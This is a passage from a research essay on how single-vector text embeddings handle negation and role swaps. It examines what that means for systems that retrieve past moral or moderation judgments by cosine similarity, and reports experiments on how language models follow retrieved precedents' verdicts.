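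The two denials are therefore no more similar than "chair" and "penguin", which violates the last negation condition. Each of Kang and colleagues' proofs shows that categories conflict with one of the other groups. This is a narrower result than their summary claims, which is that no such space can satisfy any two of the four groups.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, apply the argument to text. They assume that each sentence has one unit vector, that decisions depend only on the cosine between these vectors, and that the scorer has no access to individual tokens. All three assumptions hold for an ordinary single-vector encoder. They also assume that a sentence must stay close to its main content, so its vector is approximately the normalised sum of the vectors for its parts.

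The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Ralev and colleagues conclude that not all pairs differing only in binding, roles or negation can be kept further apart than paraphrases by a fixed margin. They call this theorem informal and refer to Kang and colleagues for the proofs. They also predict that training an encoder to separate such pairs will make it worse at general search, and they tested this prediction on four encoders.

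### Where the argument depends on an added assumption

Lo replies that the basic conditions can be met together. Lo keeps the requirement that every object in an image score higher against that image than any absent object. The second requirement is that an image's own caption score higher, by some margin, than the caption of any other scene, including one with swapped attributes. Vectors that meet both requirements exist whenever a scene contains no more than half as many objects as the vectors have dimensions. CLIP's 512 dimensions would allow 256 objects, far more than any caption mentions.

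A small example shows how this is possible. Give "car", "ball" and "tree" perpendicular unit vectors, and reserve one more perpendicular direction, $w$, for the pairing of colours and objects. Then place the two scenes at

$$\frac{\text{car} + \text{ball} + 0.5w}{1.5} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{car} + \text{ball} - 0.5w}{1.5}$$

Both scenes have a cosine of 0.67 with "car" and "ball" and 0 with "tree", so in both, the objects present score higher than the absent one. The two scenes have a cosine of 0.78 with each other, so if each caption had the same vector as its scene, the correct caption would score clearly higher than the swapped one.

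Kang and colleagues miss arrangements like this because they consider only the single best vector, which leaves no room to record the pairing. The category condition requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones, and many vectors meet it. They did check that the two scenes stay almost indistinguishable when random noise is added, but random noise carries no information about the pairing, so the check doesn't rule out a direction reserved for it.

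Lo's conditions don't include negation, so the reply doesn't address that part directly. However, the proof again treats a ranking as an optimum, and a similar construction avoids this. In it, the vectors for "chair" and "penguin" are perpendicular, and each denial combines equal parts of the opposite of its object's vector and a "not" direction that all denials share. The cosine is then −0.71 between "chair" and "not a chair", 0 between "chair" and "penguin", and 0.5 between the two denials. These satisfy all three negation conditions in the table.

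The argument therefore assumes that the vector of a whole is exactly the sum of the vectors of its parts. Using cosine similarity and unit vectors does not require this. Real encoders come fairly close to it, probably because of averaging and topic-based training, both of which a developer can change. In the text version, the equality is only approximate, so the vector can still have a small component that records roles or polarity.

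For text, one of the negation conditions can also be rejected as too strict. Under it, a sentence must be less similar to its denial than to anything else, so "Tom may read the diary" would have to be closer to a sentence about share prices than to "Tom may not read the diary". In a search for precedents, the denial only has to score below a paraphrase. The example with 95% topic and 5% polarity already meets this requirement when the paraphrase's topic part is close enough to that of the original sentence.

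There is a real but weaker geometric limit. Lo proves that if two captions with swapped attributes both have a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with a fixed vector that depends only on the words they share, the distance between the captions is at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$. A model that places every text close to others with the same words therefore can't also place swapped versions far apart.

Lo measured this for the text encoders of 18 existing models, using captions with two objects and two colours. The average distance between swapped captions was 0.20 to 0.32, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.95 to 0.98. The limits for the same models were 0.74 to 1.25, and each model reached only about 25% to 35% of its limit. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions as negatives, reached the highest percentage. But it also differed from the others in its data and in how many of its parameters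 were retrained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. Since all 18 models were far below their limits, geometry probably isn't what stops them from separating swapped captions further.

### The number of dimensions is a separate limit

Another theorem about embeddings often comes up in the same discussions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many different sets of results a search can return. Take $n$ documents and suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents there must be some query that ranks exactly those $k$ on top. Suppose also that the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$. The number of dimensions $d$ then has to satisfy

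$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions.

With one million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula requires at least 52 dimensions for sets of 10 results, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. In practice, vectors need more dimensions than this. Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without using any text, so that every pair of documents could be the top two results for some query. Extrapolating from small tests, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions stop being enough at about four million documents, and 4,096 at about 250 million.

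This limit comes from the number of combinations, so it hardly constrains telling a case from its opposite. For a store that contains only those two cases and returns one of them, $\binom{2}{1} = 2$ and the bound is 0.29, so the theorem allows even a single dimension. Returning any chosen case out of a million as the top result requires at least six. An encoder with 768 or more dimensions has plenty of room to represent a "not", and its failure to separate two diary stories is no evidence that it has too few dimensions.

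Later work suggests that dimension is rarely the main obstacle, even for ordinary search. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) presents a proof that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept real document embeddings fixed and, for each query in 20 collections, searched directly for a query vector that would rank the right documents at the top. On nearly all the collections, the vectors found this way retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on average, even with DistilBERT, a small encoder. The vectors that trained encoders produced for the same queries rarely retrieved more than 50%.

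Further training helped only with queries the encoders had already seen. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 98.2% of the right documents for its training queries and 24.5% for new ones. The directly optimised vectors have an unfair advantage, because the search that produces them uses the correct answers. Still, they show that much better results are possible with these document vectors, and that the difficulty is learning to turn a query into the right vector.

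Wikum and colleagues also built an artificial task in which changing one keyword can completely change which documents are correct. A small network can solve the task perfectly, but they proved that any method that learns only from aggregate statistics of the training data would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, this includes ordinary gradient training. The result may bear on negation, because "not" also reverses an answer with a single word. However, the task combines keywords in hidden ways that ordinary negation does not, and encoders can learn negation at least partly.

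### Evidence that the vector does record the "not"

If training and weighting are the main causes, some trace of the negation should remain in the vector, and several experiments have found one. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted CLIP's embedding of a concept from its embedding of "not" followed by that concept. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between concepts, so adding "not" moves the embedding in a fairly consistent direction. When they scored images by this direction alone, images without the concept scored higher than images with it in 70% of comparisons.

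A simple classifier can use the same kind of signal. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a linear classifier on CLIP's text vectors to distinguish captions from their negated versions, then takes a direction from its weights to steer other embeddings towards negation.

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) combines several statistical tests into one score for how strongly each dimension of a BERT embedding responds to a change in the sentence. The embeddings come from BERT itself, before any contrastive training. For negation, 13 dimensions scored 0.8 or higher, and the strongest reached 0.9987. These dimensions respond clearly to negation, but cosine similarity adds up contributions from every dimension, so a few responsive ones can easily have little effect on the total.

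For sentence embeddings trained on similarity, the closest evidence comes from a study of Reddit users. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, wanted to represent comments that disagreed with a news headline. They needed a vector for the opposite of the headline but had no text for it, so they trained a map that estimates it from the headline's own vector $h$:

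$$h(\neg P) \approx A\,h(P) + b$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every sentence. Bayiz and colleagues fitted them on pairs of contradictory sentences, embedded with the encoder all-distilroberta-v1. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the estimate had an average cosine of 0.79 with the true vector of the contradicting sentence.

A high cosine alone would be weak evidence here, because if an encoder ignored negation completely, a map that changed nothing would score 1. The useful comparison is with the unchanged vector. Bayiz and colleagues report that reversing the sign of the original vector gives a cosine of −0.12, so leaving it unchanged must give 0.12. The map therefore captures a large and regular difference between contradictory sentences.

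The 0.12 is far below the cosines of 0.9 and more that sentences usually have with their negations, because the sentences in these pairs could differ in many words. People wrote one sentence that followed from a given statement and another that contradicted it. The map may therefore have learned typical changes of content, such as from standing to sitting, along with negation. Bayiz and colleagues show that an encoder arranges contradictions predictably, but they don't show how clearly it records a "not" when no other word changes.

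A signal that a classifier can detect may still be too small to affect the cosine, but a different scoring method could give it more weight. In the example with 95% topic and 5% polarity, multiplying the polarity part by four before taking the cosine lowers the negation's score from 0.90 to 0.09. The paraphrase with a topic cosine of 0.85 rises from 0.86 to 0.92 and now scores far above the negation.

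Alshehri and colleagues tried something similar on CLIP. They split each query's vector into a part explained by the vectors for its concepts and a remainder, then gave the remainder more weight. With the original vector of a query like "no dog", an image without a dog scored higher than one with a dog in only 12% of comparisons. Amplifying the remainder raised this to about 66%, which is better than guessing but still far from reliable. It did not help with "neither A nor B", because images containing the unwanted objects scored higher on the remainder itself.

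## Retrieving past value judgments by similarity

An encoder that records a "not" but gives it little weight is a particular problem for programs that look up past judgments, because they use ordinary cosine similarity to decide which cases anyone will read. Case Law Grounding shows in detail how such a lookup can work.

### How Case Law Grounding reaches a decision

Chen and Zhang modelled their method on courts that follow earlier decisions. The first step is to find stored cases that might be relevant. Lawyers do this with specialised indexes, which record things like the jurisdiction and circumstances of each case. An online community has no such index, so Chen and Zhang use embeddings. They embed cases with text-embedding-3-large, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and retrieve the 15 past cases with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.

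This model scored below chance on NevIR, but in Case Law Grounding the search only has to include the best precedent among the 15, not rank it first.

Next, a person or a language model reads the retrieved cases and sorts them. A case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. It gets the label "Doesn't Apply" if it differs in some critical respect, so that the reasons for the old decision don't apply to the new case. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, and it doesn't imply the opposite decision. For example, whether a dispute involves a minor or an adult may change the argument but not the outcome.

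The program then decides by vote. Each precedent adds one vote for the decision people made on it, and the most common decision wins. In a tie, the program follows the closest precedent. If the reader has rejected all 15 cases, the program treats them as tied and follows the closest one.

### Precedents compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang tested the method on deciding whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment and on rating how toxic a social media post is from 1 to 5. They used the moderators' actual decisions and the relevant group's average ratings as the correct answers.

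The 95 participants were 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers who had seen toxic posts online, some of whom had also been targets of such posts. Each participant judged ten cases using either the retrieved precedents or a list of written rules. A language model, gpt-4-turbo-preview, did the same tasks. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules.

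| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Have seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Have seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large in four groups, but the samples are small. In r/Coronavirus, participants judged a single batch of ten comments. The fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, is a forum where people discuss who behaved badly in a personal conflict.

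After sorting the cases, participants also made a free decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. Reading similar cases was therefore not enough to produce a clear improvement, and the gains depended on the vote of the selected precedents. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules, while the vote brought no significant gain.

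Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's lenient moderation makes precedents and rules harder to tell apart, but that wouldn't explain why the free decisions did so well. Similar comments there may often have received different decisions, which would make a vote less reliable than a person's own reading, though the experiment can't confirm this or rule it out.

It also doesn't show how the method handles minimal pairs, where the decision may depend on one word, as it could in a dispute about a diary. Many moderation decisions probably depend instead on a comment's subject and tone, which embeddings represent well. For example, one of the comments invites people to a chat server for a game, and a moderator who has seen decisions on a few other advertisements can tell how to handle it.

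### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang also worked out what would have happened with only 1, 3, 5 or 10 retrieved cases, by discarding any selected precedents ranked below each cutoff. They compared the results with two reference lines. The "oracle" line assumes perfect selection, so it counts a decision as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the right decision. In the nearest-neighbour line, every retrieved case votes, without any selection.

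With few retrieved cases, even the oracle often falls short of perfect accuracy, because for some new cases none of the retrieved ones has the right decision. With more cases it reaches perfect accuracy more consistently. But this says little about the quality of the search. If a share $q$ of the stored cases has the right decision, then $k$ cases picked at random include at least one of them with probability

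$$1-(1-q)^k$$

When "keep" and "remove" are equally common, one random case has the right decision 50% of the time, three include at least one with the right decision 87.5% of the time, and 15 do so 99.997% of the time. With five equally common toxicity ratings, 15 random cases would include the right rating 96.5% of the time. A near-perfect oracle score therefore shows that the list contains a case with the right decision, but not that this case is relevant to the new one.

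The accuracy of the method itself did not vary consistently with the number of cases, $k$. It levelled off at about three cases for the crowd workers who had never been targets and at about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. No difference between neighbouring values of $k$ was statistically significant, but the results were erratic with very few cases. Chen and Zhang suggest this may be because the nearest cases are similar but not very relevant, or because a good precedent narrowly misses the cutoff.

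### A repository full of near-copies

Reddit moderators' decisions cover only the cases that happen to come up. *Case Repositories* describes a way to fill the gaps deliberately. The project began with 33 legal questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the facts that would affect how an AI system should answer them. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows advertisements. The experts wanted to know, among other things, where the company operates, whether any users are minors and whether the advertisers also collect data.

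GPT-4 then wrote variants that changed one of these facts. In one variant of the game question, the advertisers collect no data; in another, they collect data independently; and in a third, they share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public rate how appropriate each kind of answer, from a refusal to specific legal information, would be for each variant.

Such a repository includes, by design, cases that differ in one important fact, which makes it hard to search by embedding. The variants also differ in unimportant wording. The owner "runs" the company in one, "operates" it in another and is its "proprietor" in the third. A new user whose advertisers share data might use the wording of the variant in which advertisers collect no data, and the search could then rank that variant first.

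*Case Repositories* leaves open how a system should find the right entry, so this is a risk of searching with embeddings, not a fault in the proposal. A search that returned all three variants would avoid the problem if a later step could choose the right one.

### Merging duplicate values in the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected people's values instead of their verdicts. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It summarised each person's answer as a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making a choice. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", includes signs that someone is really interested and opportunities to guide them towards their passions.

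Participants then read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each judgment applied to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The judgments produced a moral graph of 85 values and 100 links. A link means that most participants who judged the pair considered one value wiser than the other in a given context.

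Two people may describe the same value in different words, so the program uses embeddings to merge duplicates. It embeds the card's list of things to pay attention to, without the title, and looks for existing cards with nearby embeddings. A language model then checks whether any of them expresses the same value, using strict criteria. For instance, both lists must direct a person's attention to exactly the same things, at roughly the same level of detail. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents what they care about.

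The embedding only proposes candidates here, and either the language model or the participant can reject a card that is close but different. Afterwards, 95% of participants felt that their merged value represented them well. This figure doesn't measure how many duplicates the search missed. If two versions of one value have distant embeddings, the language model never compares them and the graph keeps both, which could divide support between them.

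Using the graph requires another match. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 described the current point in a conversation with a short phrase, and the system matched that phrase to the contexts in the graph to find the right value. They don't specify whether this match used embeddings.

### Wrong cases found and right cases missed

Suppose a new case reads "Tom read Ana's diary after she said he could not." One stored case is identical except that Ana said he could, and people judged that Tom did nothing wrong. Another reads "Priya asked her brother to leave her letters alone, but he opened them", and people judged that he had wronged her. Priya's case is the better precedent because her brother, like Tom, read private writing against the owner's wishes, but the first stored case shares almost all its words with the new one.

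A search by cosine similarity can rank the near-copy with the opposite verdict first, and it can leave out Priya's case, which is relevant but worded differently. If the program retrieves only one case, both errors happen together. With a longer list, the near-copy may do little harm as long as Priya's case is also on it. Leaving out Priya's case is harder to repair, because a reader can't select a precedent that the search didn't return.

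Whether the list includes Priya's case depends on how many others score higher. If a share $p$ of the $N$ stored cases has a higher cosine similarity to the new case, the search returns Priya's case only when

$$pN < k$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $k$ is 15, one case in a store of 1,000 scores higher than Priya's, and the search finds Priya's. In a store of 100,000, about 100 cases score higher and fill the list. A larger store is also more likely to contain a good precedent with similar wording, so the results don't necessarily get worse as the store grows. But a list length that works for a small store may be too short for a large one.

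The earlier tests of negation, swapped roles and small details mostly use nearly identical texts. Research on analogies offers better evidence about relevant cases that look different.

### Stories with the same point but different details

Psychologists who study analogies distinguish between the things in a situation and the relations between them. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, explain the standard theory by comparing an atom to the solar system. Electrons are not much like planets, but they orbit a nucleus roughly as planets orbit the sun. Two situations are literally similar if they share both things and relations. If they share only relations, they are analogous, and if they share only things, the similarity is called "mere appearance".

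An embedding search should do well with literal similarity. Priya's case is closer to an analogy, since her letters and her brother correspond to Ana's diary and Tom. The near-copy with the opposite verdict is close to mere appearance, although it shares some relations too, since Tom reads the diary in both versions and only Ana's answer changes.

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can match stories by their message rather than their surface details. Each of its 1,096 items has a main story and two candidates. One candidate illustrates the same proverb as the main story, such as "no pain, no gain", and the other has a different message. Either candidate may resemble the main story in its characters, relationships, actions, goals or location. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 chose the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the main story, and two people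 answered a sample of 120 items. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Candidate with the same message | Candidate with another message | Encoder | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar on the surface | Different on the surface | 84.3% | 98.6% |
| Similar on the surface | Similar on the surface | 71.5% | 97.2% |
| Different on the surface | Different on the surface | 12.6% | 96.8% |
| Different on the surface | Similar on the surface | 1.0% | 91.4% |

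The last row corresponds to the situation with the diary and the letters, and there the encoder almost always chose the wrong story. But this score exaggerates the problem. To find stories that differed on the surface, Sourati and colleagues used sentence embeddings to pick the least similar story with the same proverb, which built part of the encoder's failure into the test. The low scores show that stories with the same message can be far apart in the embedding space even though people easily see the connection, but they don't show how often this happens.

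Sharing a proverb is also a looser connection than a precedent needs. Two stories about effort and reward may raise quite different moral questions.

*STORYANALOGY* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) measured the two kinds of similarity separately. Crowd workers rated 24,388 pairs of very short stories from 0 to 3, once for shared things and topics and once for shared relations. In one pair, Tom has the wrong key to an entrance and Jane has the wrong password for a website. The pair scored 1.0 for things and 2.7 for relations.

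The rank correlations in the table show how well cosine similarities from two encoders follow these ratings. The row for human experts shows how well their ratings agreed with those of the crowd workers.

| | Things | Relations | Analogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.372 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| RoBERTa, trained on these ratings | 0.287 | 0.432 | 0.250 |
| Human experts | 0.647 | 0.699 | 0.625 |

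The analogy score is the relation rating divided by one plus the rating for things. OpenAI's encoder has almost no correlation with it, and Cheng and colleagues correctly conclude that such embeddings suit searches for literal similarity but not for analogies. A search for precedents doesn't need a high analogy score, though, because shared details lower the score. The key and the password, rated 1.0 for things and 2.7 for relations, score 2.7/2.0, or 1.35. Two stories about confused memories, rated 2.7 for things and 3.0 for relations, score 3.0/3.7, or 0.81. If these were court cases, the two stories about memory would be the better match.

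The relations column is therefore more informative for precedents. OpenAI's encoder correlated with those ratings at 0.269, far below the experts' 0.699. On pairs based on everyday social stories, which are the most like moral disputes, its correlation was 0.217. An average of older word vectors for the verbs alone reached 0.342, perhaps because verbs describe what people did to one another.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model write pairs of stories that were likely to be analogies, so their data probably contains fewer completely unrelated stories, which an encoder can easily reject, than a real store would. OpenAI has since released newer encoders to replace this one, including the one used in Case Law Grounding. The exact correlations may not carry over, but the results support the concern that a search can miss a case like Priya's.

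People have a similar weakness. According to Petersen and colleagues, they prefer analogies based on relations when they can compare two situations, but surface similarity strongly affects which situations they remember. The theory treats remembering a case (retrieval) and working out which parts correspond (mapping) as different processes. In the diary case, mapping would match Ana with Priya and Tom with the brother, then compare what each owner had allowed, a comparison that cosine similarity doesn't make.

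### The case for keeping an opposite precedent

When two similar cases had opposite outcomes, lawyers look for the difference that explains this and ask which of the two the new case matches on that point. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* applies this approach to case repositories. Suppose several cases about an internet service differ only in the user's age, and people's decisions change when the user is an adult. A model given these cases together could learn that age matters and at what age the decisions change.

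On this view, the near-copy in which Ana gave permission is a good search result. Compared with the new case, it highlights permission more clearly than a case that differs in many ways would. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church as an example to his son. The son can't tell from this alone which parts of the act to copy. A single precedent leaves the same uncertainty, and a second one with one different fact and a different verdict removes some of it.

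The defence is convincing as long as a step after the search finds the difference. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* repeats the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that any two cases are alike in endless ways and different in endless ways. Comparing them requires some idea of which similarities matter. With cosine similarity, training has already fixed which similarities count, and they are mostly similarities of topic. The later step has to compare the cases on the points that matter to the dispute.

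The reader therefore needs the full text of both cases. A similarity of 0.95 between the two diary cases doesn't show that the remaining difference is permission. The reader also needs the old verdict, and preferably the reasons for it, because two cases usually differ in several ways and the verdict alone doesn't show which difference was decisive. Separately, showing a verdict to a language model may influence its judgment.

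The instructions have to tell the language model to look for the decisive difference. Chen and Zhang's definition of "Doesn't Apply" does this, but their instructions to the model are looser. They define a relevant decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". By that standard the opposite diary case is highly relevant, and a model that followed the instructions literally would give it a vote.

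It also helps to see several precedents at once. Participants in the experiment saw the whole list, so they could notice when two nearly identical cases had different decisions. The language model judged each retrieved case in a separate request, so it couldn't make that comparison. Chen and Zhang couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt for a final decision, but newer models can read far more text at a time.

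Even if a reader correctly rejects every retrieved case, the final vote can still follow one of them. If Ana gave permission in all 15 retrieved cases, a careful reader would mark them all "Doesn't Apply", but Case Law Grounding would then adopt the decision of the nearest one, that Tom did nothing wrong. Letting the program report that it found no precedent would avoid this. *Case Repositories* similarly suggests turning questions without a close match into new cases for people to judge.

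No later step can use a fact that the stored text leaves out. One participant in the moral graph study helped write a card called "Religious Adherence", which asks the AI system to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant approved it "only with fellow Christians", because encouraging people to follow another religion would violate the participant's own faith. The card the participant was shown doesn't mention this limit, so neither an embedding nor a careful reader could recover it.

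## What an opposite precedent does to the decision

Suppose someone posts a photo of a friend online after the friend has refused permission. A program searches its store of past judgments and gets the three cases below. The cases and their similarity scores are invented.

| Stored case | Cosine with the new case | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posted a photo of a friend after the friend agreed. | 0.96 | acceptable |
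| Someone posted a photo of a friend at a party after the friend agreed. | 0.94 | acceptable |
| A student put her roommate's picture on the internet without her consent. | 0.84 | wrong |

The roommate's case is the right precedent, because she hadn't consented either. In a similarity-weighted vote, each case adds its cosine to the total for its verdict:

$$S(\text{acceptable}) = 0.96 + 0.94 = 1.90, \qquad S(\text{wrong}) = 0.84$$

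The program therefore judges the new post acceptable. Taking a simple majority or following the single nearest case gives the same answer. Other weights don't help as long as they rise with similarity, because each near-copy then counts for more than the roommate's case. Two more cases like the roommate's, also at 0.84, would bring the total for "wrong" to 2.52 and reverse the outcome, but only if the search returned them.

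Ignoring cases below a minimum similarity makes the result worse. A threshold of 0.80 keeps all three cases. At 0.85, the roommate's case drops out and the vote becomes 1.90 to 0. At 0.95, only one near-copy remains, and at 0.97, no cases remain. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, state the general rule for semantic caches, which save a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. If an invalid match scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid match also admits the invalid one. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) refers to earlier work in which the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped so heavily that no single cutoff worked well.

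Case Law Grounding lets a reader exclude non-binding cases before the vote. A simpler design puts the retrieved cases and their verdicts into a language model's prompt and has the model decide. Its decision could then take into account that this friend refused, or it could follow the verdicts.

### Changing the verdicts and the facts separately

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar claims. The model was given a written policy, a new request and three past cases, and was told to apply the policy to the facts of the request. The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. Each request had two sets of them, one with facts that supported approval and one with facts that supported denial. Yao and colleagues showed each set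 with all verdicts recorded as "approve", with all recorded as "deny", and without verdicts.

They worked with paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and the US tax authority, and with the policies of six fictional organisations. They kept only borderline requests, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one to three of four attempts when given no precedents. This left 65 requests under the public policies and 34 under the fictional ones.

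In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised online co-op mode. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guarantees a refund only below two hours but allows discretion beyond that. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the request in one of six attempts. It never approved the request when shown three nearly identical precedents recorded as denied, one of which described 120 hours of play. When Yao and colleagues changed only the three recorded verdicts to "approve", DeepSeek approved the request all six times.

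The table shows average changes in approval, in percentage points. The verdict effect is the change when the recorded verdicts switch from "deny" to "approve" while the facts stay the same. The facts effect is the change when near-copies that support approval replace those that support denial, with no verdicts shown.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict effect, fictional policies | +53.7 | +31.2 | +30.9 |
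| Verdict effect, public policies | +41.7 | +32.7 | not tested |
| Facts effect, public policies | −26.2 | −21.0 | not tested |

Precedents shifted decisions towards their recorded verdicts by about 30 to 55 points. In a separate comparison, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Some of that reduction may come from a lower starting point, because reasoning also cut approval without precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%.

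### When the recorded verdicts are correct

The facts had the opposite effect from the verdicts. Near-copies that deserved approval made the new request less likely to be approved, possibly because three hours of play looks worse beside three cases with less than two hours.

This comparison could be good reasoning if it exposed a real defect in the request. To check, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the public-policy requests using only the written rules. The facts effect was −24.6 points on requests these people would approve and −23.3 on those they would deny, so the comparison also moved the model away from approvals that people considered correct. The model may be counting every missing feature against the request, whether or not the rules make it decisive, or good precedents may raise its standard for approval. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

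DeepSeek's approval rates on the public policies show how the two effects combine. Without any precedents, it approved 55.1% of the time.

| Recorded verdicts | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The verdicts match the facts in two of these cells, 44.1% and 28.7%. These two figures differ by 15 points, much less than the verdict effect, because the facts offset part of that effect. This smaller difference is the better guide to how an opposite precedent affects the decision when the precedent's verdict is correct for its own facts, as in the photo example.

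Both rates are below the 55.1% without precedents. Three correctly denied near-copies roughly halve the chance of approval for a request that deserves it. When a request deserves denial, three correctly approved near-copies don't make wrongful approval more likely on average, and may make it less likely. The near-copies in the photo example were judged acceptable, so a language model might handle them better than the vote does. The damage would be greater if the post were harmless and the friend had refused in all three near-copies.

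The precedents still affect the decision when their verdicts are left out. Without the verdicts' influence, the effect of the facts remains and separates the two sets by 26 points in the opposite direction.

### Near-copies have the strongest pull

In another run on the public policies, Yao and colleagues compared each request's own near-copies with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the verdicts changed DeepSeek's approval by 43 points with the request's own near-copies, but by only 9 points with those of the different request. The facts effect shrank much less, from −29 to −22 points.

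An embedding search tends to rank near-copies highest, so they are the cases most likely to displace a better precedent. They are also the cases whose verdicts the model follows most closely.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the two groups of precedents also differed in their facts and in the rules they involved. But older work has found similar results. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, gave language models labelled examples before asking them to label a new text. Wrong labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random, but much more when they were the new text's nearest neighbours, selected using SimCSE embeddings. When an example was identical to the new text but had the wrong label, the two models tested repeated that label in 73.9% and 81.7% of cases. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*,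 studied agents that store past tasks. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors.

A language model's decision can also stay close to a simple vote among the retrieved examples. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, with examples retrieved by all-mpnet-base-v2. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of one model's improvement from retrieval. The language models improved on the vote most when the leading labels had similar support. When all the retrieved labels agreed, the vote did as well as the models or better. If every retrieved photo case is labelled "acceptable", a language model may therefore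 offer little protection against a wrong decision.

Written rules only partly offset the effect of an opposite precedent. Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on retrieved reports of political violence but kept the correct definitions in the prompt. The model's agreement with human labels fell from 0.774 to 0.455, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the definitions, it fell to 0.407.

*The Distracting Effect*, a 2025 study of question answering, reports that even irrelevant passages had more potential to mislead the model when they ranked higher in the search results. Reranking increased this potential, because the irrelevant passages that remained were especially convincing.

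### How far the result extends

Yao and colleagues selected borderline requests, where a precedent has the most room to change the outcome. When the precedents were near-copies of a different request, the verdict effect was 11.5 points on the borderline requests and 4.0 points on a sample of other requests. They didn't test the other requests with near-copies of those same requests, which would probably have a stronger effect.

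Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that earlier "yes" or "no" answers in a conversation shifted later judgments by about five percentage points on average across 12 models. The standardised effect was roughly twice as large on items where a model was uncertain, meaning that its answers had varied without that history.

Opposite precedents can change decisions even in clear cases. Without precedents, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in all six attempts on 45 of the public-policy requests, yet switching the verdicts on their near-copies still changed its approval rate by 27 points. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, found an even larger effect in content moderation. Their system retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples for each text. When they reversed the labels on all the stored examples and removed the explanations, the system changed its verdict to "unsafe" on 99.49% of safe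 texts, nearly all of which it had classified correctly before. Only 12.29% of unsafe texts changed to "safe", which they attribute to the underlying model's safety training. They had also trained the system to use retrieved examples, so an ordinary language model might follow them less.

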